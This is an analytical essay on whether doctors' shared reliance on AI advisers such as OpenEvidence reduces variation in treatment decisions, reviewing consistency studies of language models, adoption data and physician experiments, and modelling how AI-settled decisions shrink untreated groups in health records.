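Doctors who differ in habit may also differ in skill. Currie and colleagues discuss a study by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu in which patients with possible pneumonia were in effect randomly distributed among radiologists, which made the radiologists' patients comparable. If the radiologists had differed only in how readily they diagnosed pneumonia, those who caught more true cases would also have raised more false alarms, and their results would have fallen along a single curve. The results did not fall along one curve, and their pattern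 pointed to large differences in skill. In the hypothetical drug example, doctors who favour the drug might be worse at spotting complications. Even if patients were assigned to doctors at random, all six extra deaths could then be due to those doctors' lack of skill, and the drug could be harmless.

A further assumption, monotonicity, is that no patient would get the drug only from the doctors who generally avoid it. Differences in skill make this doubtful, because a doctor who prescribes less overall may still misjudge a patient and prescribe the drug when a better diagnostician would not. Suppose that 40% of patients would get the drug only from the doctors who favour it, and 10% only from the others, so the gap in prescribing is still 30 points. If the drug raises the risk of death by 1 point in the larger group and lowers it by 2 points in the smaller, the calculation again gives 2 points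 of harm, because it counts the benefit to the smaller group as harm. The average harm across the two groups is only 0.4 points.

### Why plentiful variation can still mislead

The observational studies of hormone therapy, which the later trial contradicted, included many women who took hormones and many who didn't, so too little variation was probably not the main problem. Age differences between the women may explain part of the conflict with the trial. But if doctors prescribed hormones to healthier women, as the 1993 committee feared, the studies were partly measuring how healthy those women already were.

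In the example of the robust and frail patients, a little selection was enough to make a useless drug look good, despite ample overlap (propensities of 0.7 and 0.3). More variation of the same kind would not have helped. Hormone use could also have differed because some doctors were keener on it, and a comparison based on doctors' habits might have come closer to the truth, provided the keener doctors did not also have healthier patients. Ordinary records mix differences that come from doctors' habits with those that come from patients' health, and a high rate of disagreement is not evidence that researchers can separate them.

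### How often do the estimates match trials?

Some errors in observational studies come from careless timing. If researchers start counting survival before treatment begins, the treated group includes only people who lived long enough to be treated. Target trial emulation is meant to prevent this. Researchers write down the trial they would have run, including who could join and when follow-up would start, and apply the same rules to existing records. A Swedish study that emulated IDEAL, a trial of early against late dialysis, found, as the trial had, that timing made little difference to deaths, while conventional analyses of the records found an association in the opposite direction.

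That example comes from *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which collected 106 comparisons between emulations and the trials they copied. On average, the two gave nearly the same result. Individual pairs agreed less well, with a correlation of 0.58. In 79% of pairs the difference was small enough to be due to chance, but this test is lenient because imprecise studies pass it easily. The emulation's estimate was within 20% of the trial's in 59% of pairs, and the two matched on statistical significance in only half.

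Emulations that copied the trial's design closely agreed better with its results. Among 62 such pairs, the correlation was 0.83. An earlier project, RCT-DUPLICATE, emulated 32 trials using American insurance claims and found a similar correlation of 0.82. According to *Design differences explain variation in results between randomized trials and their non-randomized emulations*, that project chose trials whose main features were measurable in claims data. Many questions about standard treatments would not meet that condition.

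Looser comparisons show less agreement between observational studies and trials. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* covers 29 reviews of drug research and also finds little difference between the two on average. But 43.2% of its comparisons showed differences it classes as extreme, and 17.6% showed statistically significant differences in opposite directions.

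Even the better figures may overstate how well the method works. All the emulations in Wang and colleagues' review were done after the trial's results were known, and only 35% of the studies had a public protocol or registration, so researchers could have adjusted their analyses, knowingly or not, towards the known result. The review cites an earlier analysis of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came before the trial, and those observational studies markedly overestimated the treatments' effects on mortality. Research meant to raise doubts about an untested practice also comes before any trial.

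The review also provides little evidence about operations, which account for 5 of the 106 pairs, and none about instrumental-variable methods, since every emulation relied on adjusting for recorded characteristics. Tjandra and colleagues recommend treating estimates from such adjustment as hypotheses that researchers can rank for testing in trials.

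## Does AI advice vary less than doctors' own decisions?

AI advice is most likely to reduce the differences between doctors if it varies less than the decisions they make without it. Several teams have tested this by giving written cases to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and some have given the same cases to doctors. The results depend on whether the researchers asked one model the same question repeatedly, compared several models, or reworded the case.

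### Asking one model repeatedly

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to draft ethical dilemmas, which physicians edited or rejected until 50 remained. Each case has two defensible options. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding in the brain, and her parents want treatment to continue. The doctor must either continue intensive care or take her off the ventilator and keep her comfortable. Twenty-five American physicians each answered every case once, and 12 models each answered every case ten times.

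The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Here p is the share of answers that favour one of the two options. Entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and 1 if the answers split evenly. A 55–45 split gives 0.99, and even a 90–10 split gives 0.47. The physicians' median entropy was 0.855, the entropy of an 18–7 split. For 11 of the 12 models the median was zero, so each gave the same answer all ten times in at least half the cases. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases.

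The models were also about as consistent on cases that divided the physicians as on cases that didn't. The correlation between a model's entropy and the physicians' entropy averaged −0.005 across models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer to a case has little variation to correlate with anything. The researchers had instructed the models to choose one option, but when they removed that requirement and retested ten of the models, about 99% of responses still recommended a single option.

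The comparison pits 25 physicians, each asked once, against one model asked ten times. A physician asked again might well have repeated her answer too. The result matters because thousands of doctors can consult the same model. If all 25 physicians had taken one model's advice, a typical 18–7 split would have become 25–0, or close to it.

Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in a more routine kind of decision. In a 2017 survey, 137 primary care physicians considered two hypothetical patients, both obese smokers with high blood pressure. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to discuss each of 12 or 13 preventive services, such as cancer screening or help with quitting smoking. They did this once for a 40-minute visit and once for a visit with only five minutes to spare. Avnat and colleagues gave the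 same survey to seven models and had each model answer as 137 invented physicians similar to the real ones in age, sex and experience.

The models' ratings varied much less than the physicians'. The table gives the median standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the ratings of a service were.

| Patient and time available | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, 40 minutes | 0.77 | 0.40 |
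| First patient, 5 minutes | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, 40 minutes | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, 5 minutes | 1.33 | 0.53 |

The researchers also separated services on which physicians largely agreed from those on which they were split. They defined agreement as at least 75%, or at most 25%, of physicians saying they would probably discuss the service. The models matched the physicians in 94% of comparisons where physicians agreed and in 21% where they were split. A match on a split service seems to mean that the model's answers were also split. If so, the models usually gave fairly uniform answers where physicians were divided. In the short visits, 38% of physicians gave high ratings to the disputed lifestyle services, such as advice on diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the models' simulated physicians.

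The 94% match rate does not rule out a large loss of variation. If 80% of physicians would offer a service and 99% of a model's answers favour it, the two count as matching, even though dissent falls from 20% to 1%. If doctors' decisions changed in the same way, so that 99% of patients received the service instead of 80%, researchers would need about 16 times as many patients to estimate its effect with the same precision, based on the variance formula for comparing treated and untreated patients.

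Some of the lost variation may have been poor judgement. In three of the four scenarios, four of the seven models chose services with more expected years of life per service than the physicians' choices. In the other scenario, one model did.

Avnat and colleagues mostly tested smaller, cheaper models from 2025 and compared them with physicians who had answered eight years earlier. They told the models to follow the guidelines of May 2017, but could not ensure that the models ignored later knowledge. Another weakness is that they described each invented physician to the models by little more than an age, a sex, a specialty and a work pattern, so it is not surprising that the answers were similar. Real doctors also differ in their training, their colleagues and the patients they remember.

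Neither study tested a treatment whose effectiveness was in dispute. Physicians reviewing the draft dilemmas for Chandak and colleagues often rejected cases that depended mainly on clinical evidence, because the dilemmas were meant to measure values. The preventive services in the survey all had an A or B grade from the US Preventive Services Task Force, the expert panel that reviews such care. The surveyed physicians were deciding which services to fit into a visit, and a trial comparing those services with no care would not have settled that.

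In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) asked six AI tools four questions, five times each, in the spring of 2025. The questions were closer to the ones that trials answer, and all concerned matters where guidelines give limited direction and doctors are known to differ. One was whether to give blood to a heart failure patient whose haemoglobin had just fallen below the usual threshold. Another was whether to restart a blood thinner two days after treatment for a bleeding ulcer.

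These tools were much less consistent than the models in Chandak and colleagues' study. Of the 24 combinations of tool and question, 12 produced the same answer all five times, six produced a different answer once, and six split 3–2. A doctor who asked one of these tools about the blood thinner could have been told to restart it in one session and to wait in the next. Only OpenEvidence, a tool trained on biomedical literature, never changed its recommendation. But five runs are too few to detect rare changes. A tool that gives the other answer one time in ten would still give the same answer in all five runs about 59% of the time.

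Newer models may be more consistent. When Chandak and colleagues repeated their test in July 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave nearly identical answers on 92% of cases, compared with 80% for GPT-5.2. But the studies also differ in the kind of question, the amount of detail in each case and how the researchers accessed the models. Repeating Landon and colleagues' four questions with current models would be an easy way to find out whether newer models are more consistent, but nobody seems to have done it.

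Answers that agree on yes or no can still differ in what they tell the doctor to do. Among the tools that advised waiting to restart the blood thinner, the recommended wait ranged from 4 to 14 days. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), which concerns AI agents that write medical orders themselves, points out that earlier studies of repeated runs had not compared the orders. Two runs could both succeed at a task while ordering different things.

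### Comparing different models

If every model gave the same answer, it would make no difference how many of them doctors used. Chandak and colleagues found that models differ a good deal, at least in the values their choices imply. They labelled each option in a case according to whether it promoted (+1), violated (−1) or did not affect (0) each of four principles of medical ethics. The principles are autonomy, beneficence (doing good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They then fitted weights to each model's choices:

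log [p / (1 − p)] = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the share of answers choosing the first option, and each Δ is that option's label for a principle minus the second option's label. A large w_A means the model tends to choose whichever option respects the patient's wishes. The researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100% and called the set of shares a value profile.

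The average distance between two models' profiles was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians' profiles, where zero means identical. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.064 to 0.040, so the models could be somewhat less or more diverse than the physicians. Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the range of nearly all the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT-5.2, gave autonomy a weight of between 6% and 13%, against 44% for the physicians taken together. OpenAI partly funded this research, though the result does not favor its own model.

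The profiles depend on the labels, and physicians who relabelled the cases agreed with the original labels only 70% of the time. With the new labels, the top-ranked value stayed the same for just six of the 12 models. The finding that models differ is probably more reliable than the profile of any particular model.

Landon and colleagues found that recommendations differed between AI tools. Going by each tool's most frequent answer, the six tools split 4–2, 3–3, 3–3 and 5–1 on the four questions. The entropies of these splits (0.92, 1, 1 and 0.65) are in the same range as those of the physicians' splits on the ethical dilemmas. The comparison is rough, because there were only six tools and four questions, and the questions were chosen for being difficult, but it does set variation between tools against variation between physicians.

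Agreement seems to be higher on more established treatments. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases and collected 35,055 responses. For generalized anxiety, all 41 models recommended cognitive behavioural therapy at least once, and it appeared in 92.5% of responses. For borderline personality disorder, dialectical behaviour therapy, a related treatment, appeared in 98.5%. In the typical case, the most popular psychotherapy appeared in 84% of responses and the most popular drug in 60%. A response could recommend several treatments, so these figures are not shares of a total. They also combine different models, wordings and repeated runs, so the lower figure for drugs may not come from disagreement between models. The study had no comparison group of clinicians.

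This pattern is unhelpful for learning whether standard treatments work. The models differ on questions that already divide doctors, but dissent may be most needed on treatments that nearly everyone recommends. But doctors largely agree about many of those treatments without AI, and a study without clinicians can't show how much agreement the models would add.

Models that disagree on details may still share a general tendency. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (*The MedPerturb Dataset*, 2025) asked four older models and a group of medical students whether patients could look after themselves at home, needed to see a clinician, or needed tests or other resources. The models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or other resources. They were also unanimous somewhat more often than the students, but the difference was not statistically significant. Using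 several such models would do little to preserve less cautious styles of practice.

The advice from AI tools may also vary less than the number of tools on the market suggests. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, a study of questions about HIV treatment, found that models from the same family generally agreed, while models from different families agreed less. Two products built on one company's models might therefore give much the same advice.

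Models that perform similarly overall can still give different answers. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a clinical system called Doctorina matched the reference diagnosis in 82.0% of 150 cases and the general model Kimi did so in 78.7%, but in 29 cases only one of them was right. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues had three leading models grade the same answers to diagnostic cases using the same marking scheme. Gemini gave an average mark of 74%, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude gave 57%. Diagnosis and grading differ from recommending a treatment, but these results make it less likely that the leading models share a single clinical judgement.

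Differences between AI models preserve variation between doctors only if doctors use different models. Suppose that half of the available models recommend a drug, half advise against it, and doctors always follow the advice. If each model serves the same number of patients, half of the patients get the drug. If one model that recommends the drug serves 90% of patients, and the other 10% are split evenly between models for and against it, 95% get the drug. Researchers would then need about five times as many patients to estimate the drug's effect as precisely as with an even split.

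Model updates add variation over time. GPT-5.6 Sol's usual recommendation differed from GPT-5.2's on six of the 50 dilemmas. Doctors who all relied on the same product could change their practice together when the company replaced the model, but they would still agree with one another before and after the change.

### Rewording the case

Two doctors who consult the same model about similar patients will word their questions differently. If small differences in wording changed the advice, the doctors could still treat those patients differently.

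Chandak and colleagues reworded the sentences that expressed values in each dilemma, changing between 20% and 100% of the words, and tested three leading models. On average, a model's answer differed from its usual choice less than 9% of the time, compared with 3% when the researchers repeated the original text. When they reversed the meaning, for example by making a patient prefer the treatment she had refused, the figure rose to 23%. Paraphrasing alone therefore restored little of the variation seen among the physicians.

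Changes in tone had more effect in *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers changed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant, and asked five models the same three questions about home care, visits and tests. They scored the answers against the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version. GPT-4o matched that view 91.7% of the time on the original cases, slightly more often than individual physicians did. Its score fell by about 10 percentage points when the patient's language became more colourful.

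Some rewritten cases might have described a sicker or healthier patient, so the researchers looked separately at cases where the physicians' majority recommendation had not changed. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by 3.6 points on average and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model, by 13 points, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. Selecting cases this way partly explains the physicians' stability, which makes the contrast with the models less striking. The fall in the models' accuracy is still informative, but all five models were older or smaller than those in the paraphrasing test.

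Wording may also change how firmly a model advises rather than which treatment it favours. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) tested models on the same odds described as either gains or losses, such as a 90% chance of survival or a 10% chance of death. Of the 2,153 resulting changes in the models' recommendations, 98.1% were to or from "uncertain", and direct reversals between yes and no were rare. A doctor who receives an uncertain answer has to use her own judgement, so some of the variation between doctors would remain.

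The largest differences came from changing who appeared to be asking. Flathers and colleagues wrote each case as if a clinician, a relative or the patient were asking for a recommendation. For binge-eating disorder, the models suggested lisdexamfetamine, the only drug approved for the condition in the United States, in 92% of responses to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When the question was specifically about medication, the gap mostly closed, with rates of 91%, 83% and 79%. The clinician's version also named the diagnosis and used medical abbreviations, so the asker's role may not explain the whole difference.

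This kind of sensitivity would do little to preserve variation among doctors' decisions, because doctors would all ask as clinicians. With the clinician's wording, 41 models from eight companies suggested the same drug more than nine times out of ten.

Differences in advice that arise from wording are not necessarily informative, because the wording may be related to the patient's health or care. A model might recommend more tests for patients who sound frightened, but those patients may also be sicker. Even a doctor's typing habits might be related to how carefully she examines her patients.

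## How many clinicians use the same tools, and do their decisions converge?

AI advice can make doctors' decisions more alike only if many doctors consult tools that give similar advice, and then act on it. Researchers have good counts of users in the United States. They know much less about how often the advice determines a patient's treatment, and they have hardly studied whether doctors who share a tool come to treat patients more alike.

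### How widely doctors share one tool

The best usage figures are for OpenEvidence, a free service that searches medical journals and guidelines and answers clinicians' questions with citations. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues studied its use in a paper published in *JAMA* in October 2026. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, they examined 271 million queries from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. Of these clinicians, 556,200 were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Monthly active users rose from 355 to 703,265 over that period, and by the end about 90% of each month's users returned the next month.

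The average active user submitted 39.5 queries a month by June 2026, or about 28 million across all active users. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports more than 42 million queries in September. Use may have grown by half in three months, or the September figure may include people whom Patel and colleagues left out.

Recent graduates and non-surgical specialists use the service most relative to their numbers. *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026) reports the ratio of each group's use to its share of the workforce. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation, 2.00 for cancer and blood specialists and 1.88 for internal medicine, but only 0.24 for orthopaedics. About 70% of surgeons' queries were on non-surgical topics. If the service is making doctors' decisions more alike, the effect is probably larger for drug treatment than for operations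 such as tonsillectomy.

Treatment and management accounted for 33.1% of physicians' queries, and diagnosis for 13.9%. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, the researchers used a language model to sort the queries, so these shares depend on its accuracy. The share of questions outside the doctor's own field ranged from 35% among cancer specialists to 88% among emergency physicians. Doctors probably have weaker views on questions outside their field and may be more willing to accept the AI's answer.

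OpenEvidence supplied the data and employed three of the co-authors, but it did not fund the study. *JAMA*'s publisher, the AMA, also has an agreement with the company that lets its service draw on the full text of the *JAMA* journals, according to the AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*.

OpenEvidence reports more physician users than Patel and colleagues counted. Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*, which relays an NBC News report, gives the company's claim that nearly 65% of American physicians used the service in April 2026 alone, and puts their number at roughly 650,000. Patel and colleagues counted 556,200 over two and a half years. Both figures can be right only if they define physicians or users differently. If 650,000 is 65% of American physicians, then 556,200 is about 56%, and some of those may have tried the service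 only once.

### Rival tools, record systems and other countries

A tool can have many users while other tools are also heavily used. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked 101 American generalist physicians to write management plans for cases based on real requests for specialist advice. In part of the study, the physicians could use any resource. OpenEvidence (2026) announced that physicians had used its service in 22.3% of these responses, and all other external AI chatbots combined in 19.8%.

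The company stood to benefit from publicizing this. If few responses involved more than one tool, OpenEvidence accounted for about 53% of external chatbot use, a large share but far from a monopoly. The same figures imply that physicians used no external chatbot in more than half of the responses, even though they were allowed to use one.

The other half of the market matters because different models make different mistakes. Wu and colleagues also had AI models review each other's recommendations, and teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work. They suggest this is because the models' errors are only partly correlated.

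OpenEvidence could also lose its lead. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* notes that millions of clinicians worldwide rely on UpToDate, an established reference service that now has an AI version. It also reports that general-purpose models did better than both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI version in one comparison. OpenEvidence called the data "contaminated", partly because the researchers had not released one set of questions. Doctors might respond by moving to several general-purpose models, or most of them might move to the same one.

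Hospitals may have more influence on the choice of tool once it is part of the electronic health record. Stanford Medicine (2026) observed in January that doctors were often bypassing their hospitals' IT departments to use AI. According to Exame, the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York announced in March that they would make OpenEvidence available to doctors, nurses and pharmacists inside their record system. A hospital that does this gives all its staff the same tool and makes that tool easier to consult than any rival.

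Some assistants in record systems do not give treatment advice. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes one called Scout, which searches and summarizes patients' records. Senior physicians tended to ask it to synthesize information, while 20.2% of trainee doctors' requests were to extract structured data. About 95% of senior physicians' use concerned direct clinical care. A hospital could therefore report heavy use of AI in patient care even if the AI recommended few treatments, although what a summary includes can influence a decision.

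Surveys of AI use can also overstate how many doctors receive advice from AI, because they may count doctors who use it only for their notes. The American Medical Association (AMA) found that more than 80% of physicians used AI professionally, but Wu and colleagues point out that some of the growth in doctors' use of language models comes from software that writes up consultations.

OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom in 2026, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire's *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). Even if all American doctors came to follow its advice, many European doctors would not be using it. This would preserve some differences in practice between countries, but patients and health systems also differ, so comparing countries is a poor substitute for comparing doctors in one hospital. European doctors can also consult general-purpose chatbots,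 whose advice may be much the same as OpenEvidence's.

### Asking is not following

Patel and colleagues measured the questions clinicians asked, not the treatments they gave. *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog post by Nonalgorithmic, points out that the study therefore cannot show whether the answers changed anyone's care. For example, a doctor who asks about a drug's dose may already have chosen the drug. Mint describes one doctor who used OpenEvidence to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan rather than an X-ray. An emergency physician said that she usually reads the papers OpenEvidence cites.

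Bagla et al. (2026) found that the American hospital physicians they studied used AI mainly to supplement their own decision-making. Realtid's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes a Mayo Clinic study in which OpenEvidence gave correct recommendations for five patient cases but had a more limited effect on treatment decisions. Five cases are too few to support a general conclusion, and Avvenire notes that the clinic is an investor in OpenEvidence. But one would expect a limited effect if doctors often consult the service about something they have more or less decided.

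Doctors also seem to make most decisions without the service, since those who use it submit about 37 queries a month, about 12 of them on treatment. A doctor who saw 300 patients a month, a figure chosen only for illustration, would ask about one treatment question for every 25 patients.

The effect on particular decisions could be much larger than this average. Doctors presumably consult these tools when they are unsure, and they are more likely to disagree about those cases than about routine ones. A tool consulted for 4% of patients could remove much more than 4% of the variation between doctors, if those were the patients whom different doctors would have treated differently.

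### Experiments on doctors' decisions

Most experiments on AI advice report only whether doctors' average performance improved. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) also examined how much doctors differed. The researchers chose sepsis because treatment varies widely and nobody has established the best approach. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients described on a computer. Each doctor saw 16 cases. For some cases they had no extra information, and for others they saw other doctors' doses, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a simple explanation.

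The AI's recommendations changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour, a statistically significant change. Doses varied less from doctor to doctor when the recommended dose was lower than the average among doctors without advice, and more when it was higher. Doctors who saw their peers' doses showed the same pattern, so it was not specific to AI.

Nagendran and colleagues concluded that such systems might have a mixed effect on practice variation in real hospitals. Part of the pattern may arise because a dose cannot be less than zero, so low doses have less room to vary. The AI was a specialized system that recommended a single number, not a language model that a doctor can question. The doctors were treating written cases and were not a random sample of the profession.

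Advice can widen differences for another reason, which is that some doctors follow it and others do not. Suppose that doctors' usual doses have a standard deviation of σ, and an AI recommends a dose that is g away from their average. If a random half of the doctors take the recommended dose and the rest ignore it, the variance of the doses changes from σ² to

½σ² + ¼g²

The first term is the variation left among the doctors who ignored the advice, and the second comes from the gap between the two groups. The total is smaller than σ² only if g is less than about 1.4σ, so advice makes doctors' decisions more alike when it is close to usual practice and more varied when it is far from it.

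The same applies to a choice between treating and not treating. Suppose that 90% of doctors would prescribe a drug without AI advice, and that half of all doctors follow an AI's advice. Then 95% of doctors will prescribe the drug if the AI recommends it, and 45% will if the AI advises against it. The worry about lock-in is based on the assumption that AI tools follow current consensus, and in that case partial adherence is enough to reduce variation. A tool that often departed from consensus could increase variation, at least until most doctors followed its advice.

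The physician experiment by Wu and colleagues is more recent and used a much stronger model. Each of the 101 physicians worked on six cases: two without AI, two with a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they chose. Plans were better on average in both conditions that allowed AI. But some physicians did not use it, and those who did averaged only 1.8 rounds of messages per case. An analysis of 222 consultations by 72 physicians found that they left many of the chatbot's sound recommendations out of their plans. Physicians with AI also scored lower than leading models did alone.

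These physicians clearly did not copy the AI's plan. Their decisions may still have become somewhat more alike, because doctors who improve make more of the same good choices. If the share of doctors who include a beneficial test in their plans rises from 60% to 80%, the chance that two doctors agree about it rises from 52% to 68%. That would reduce unwarranted variation and benefit patients.

The scores show much less about agreement on disputed treatments. At least three physicians rated each possible action from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher, or including one rated 3 or lower, counted as a potential harm. Including or leaving out an action rated from 4 to 6, whose value the physicians considered uncertain, did not. If every doctor with the chatbot had started to recommend the same uncertain treatment, the count of potential harms would not have changed.

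Wu and colleagues' data could probably show whether doctors who use the same chatbot make more similar decisions. The data include 606 responses to 100 cases, or about six per case, two in each condition. For each case, researchers could check whether the two doctors who had the chatbot agreed about an uncertain action, and do the same for the two who had no AI. With 100 pairs in each condition, they would have a good chance of detecting a rise in agreement from 50% to 70%, but would probably miss a rise of a few percentage points.

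Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center's *Better Together* (2025) describes another randomized trial in which physicians performed better with AI. This is also evidence about the quality of decisions rather than their convergence, because doctors can improve on average without agreeing more on contested questions.

### The missing study of real care

No published study appears to have compared practice variation in insurance claims or hospital records before and after doctors began using the same AI adviser. The claim that such advice reduces variation in real care is therefore untested. The evidence for it comes from the consistency of the models' answers, the number of doctors who use them, and experiments with written cases. The evidence against it comes from tonsillectomy, where stricter guidelines did not measurably reduce variation.

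Experiments may also overstate how much doctors use AI at work. Yesil's website summarizes a prospective trial in an emergency department in which doctors stopped using an AI tool as their shifts went on. If that is common, the same doctor might follow the AI early in a shift and fall back on her own habits later.

The way OpenEvidence spread makes a before-and-after study harder. Doctors signed up individually, so insurance claims don't show who consulted it or when. They signed up within about two years, and new drugs and guidelines could also have changed treatment during that time. Hospitals that build a tool into their records at different times would provide a better comparison. Researchers could measure how much doctors' decisions differed within each hospital before and after the tool was added, and compare the trend with hospitals that didn't have it yet.

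### Estimating the share of decisions settled by the AI

The share of decisions settled by the AI, written s, is the fraction of clinicians who use a tool multiplied by the fraction of their decisions that its advice determines. It helps to split the second fraction into two parts:

s = a × c × f

Here a is the fraction of clinicians who use the tool, c is the fraction of relevant decisions on which they consult it, and f is the fraction of those consultations in which they would do whatever it recommended. If busy doctors use the tool more than others, a should be weighted by the number of patients each clinician treats.

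The hardest part to measure is f, because a doctor who agrees with the AI may have been going to make the same choice anyway. Suppose that 70% of doctors would prescribe a drug without advice, and 85% prescribe it when the AI recommends it. The agreement rate is 85%, but the advice can have changed the decisions only of the 30% who would not have prescribed the drug. Half of them changed their minds:

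f = (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.5

This assumes that the doctors who would have prescribed the drug anyway are as open to advice as the others. An experiment with written cases could avoid that assumption by randomly varying the advice. If 85% of doctors prescribe the drug when the AI recommends it and 35% do so when the AI advises against it, f is the difference, again 0.5, provided nobody does the opposite of what the AI recommends. Researchers would have to choose cases in which either option was defensible.

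Asking doctors how much the AI influences them is unlikely to produce accurate answers. In Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, neither doctors' ratings of how useful they found the AI's explanations nor their general attitude to AI predicted how closely they followed its recommendations.

The table gives three hypothetical estimates of s. The first uses the illustrative figure of one treatment question per 25 patients and counts one treatment decision per patient. The second is for a tool that doctors consult about most patients who need one particular difficult decision. The third is for a record system that displays the advice for every patient.

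| Hypothetical case | Clinicians using the tool (a) | Decisions on which they consult it (c) | Consultations in which they would follow it (f) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All treatment decisions | 55% | 4% | 50% | 1.1% |
| One difficult decision | 55% | 60% | 50% | 16.5% |
| Advice shown for every patient | 90% | 100% | 50% | 45% |

Only the adoption figure in the first two rows has much evidence behind it. Because the rows differ, a single national value of s would be of little use. Researchers need a separate value for each tool and each decision, such as whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer. Two tools' shares can be added together when they recommend the same treatment, but not when they disagree, because each tool then moves its users toward a different treatment.

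To estimate s for a real decision, researchers would need to know which patients faced it, whether the doctor consulted the tool first, what the tool recommended and what the doctor then did. They would also need comparable decisions made without the advice, which they could get by recording doctors' plans before they see the answer or by giving some doctors, chosen at random, access before others. OpenEvidence has the questions and answers, and hospitals have records of the treatments. Mount Sinai and other hospitals that have connected the service to their records may be able to link the two.

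## What happens to health data when most doctors follow one AI?

When an AI settles a share s of the decisions about a treatment, it changes the records that researchers use to find out whether the treatment works. Fewer patients go without the treatment, and those who do may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

### How the propensity changes

Suppose that doctors without AI would treat patients of type x with probability e(x), the propensity. The AI policy, π(x), is the rule for what the AI recommends. It equals 1 for patients the AI would treat and 0 for patients it would not. In a share s of decisions the patient gets whatever the AI recommends, and in the rest doctors decide as they did before. The new propensity is therefore

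e'(x) = (1 − s)e(x) + sπ(x)

If doctors were evenly split (e = 0.5), the AI recommends the treatment (π = 1), and s = 0.65, the new propensity is 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 1 = 0.825. Of every 1,000 such patients, 175 now go without the treatment, down from 500.

When outcomes vary equally in both groups, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to 1/[e(1 − e)]. Starting from an even split, the number of patients needed for the same precision therefore grows by a factor of

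1 / [4e'(1 − e')]

Because e' = (1 + s)/2 in this case, the number of patients needed rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s²), where s is the share of decisions the AI settles. An AI that settles a tenth of decisions raises the number by only 1%, because s² is tiny when s is small. The factor is 1.7 at s = 0.65, 5.3 at s = 0.9 and 50 at s = 0.99.

The loss is slow at first because the estimate compares the average for treated patients with the average for untreated patients. Moving a few patients from one group to the other makes one average less precise and the other more precise, and these changes nearly cancel out. Once few untreated patients remain, almost all the uncertainty comes from them. Halving their number then nearly doubles the sample needed, as when s rises from 0.98 to 0.99.

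For many treatments, doctors start out closer to agreement than an even split. The table compares an even split with a treatment that 90% of patients already received, using the two larger hypothetical values of s from the previous section: 16.5% for a tool that doctors consult about one difficult decision and 45% for advice displayed for every patient.

| Share settled by the AI (s) | Untreated per 1,000, from an even split | Growth in patients needed | Untreated per 1,000, from 90% treated | Growth in patients needed |
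|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.165 | 418 | 1.03 | 84 | 1.2 |
| 0.45 | 275 | 1.25 | 55 | 1.7 |
| 0.65 | 175 | 1.7 | 35 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 | 1 | 90 |

When the starting point is 90%, the factor is close to 1/(1 − s), so it begins to rise as soon as s does. The argument about lock-in mostly concerns treatments like this, where few doctors dissent to begin with. But at the values of s that seem plausible for today's tools, the growth is modest in both columns, and most large databases could absorb it.

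Whether researchers can collect a much larger sample depends on how common the condition is. A comparison that needs about 7,600 patients when doctors are evenly split would need about 380,000 at s = 0.99, of whom only 1,900 would be untreated. A national heart attack registry might record that many patients over several years, but a registry for a rare cancer never will.

Advice that departs from usual practice can instead improve the data. If 90% of patients were getting a treatment and the AI advises against it, the propensity falls to 0.5 when s reaches 0.44, which gives researchers the best possible balance between treated and untreated patients.

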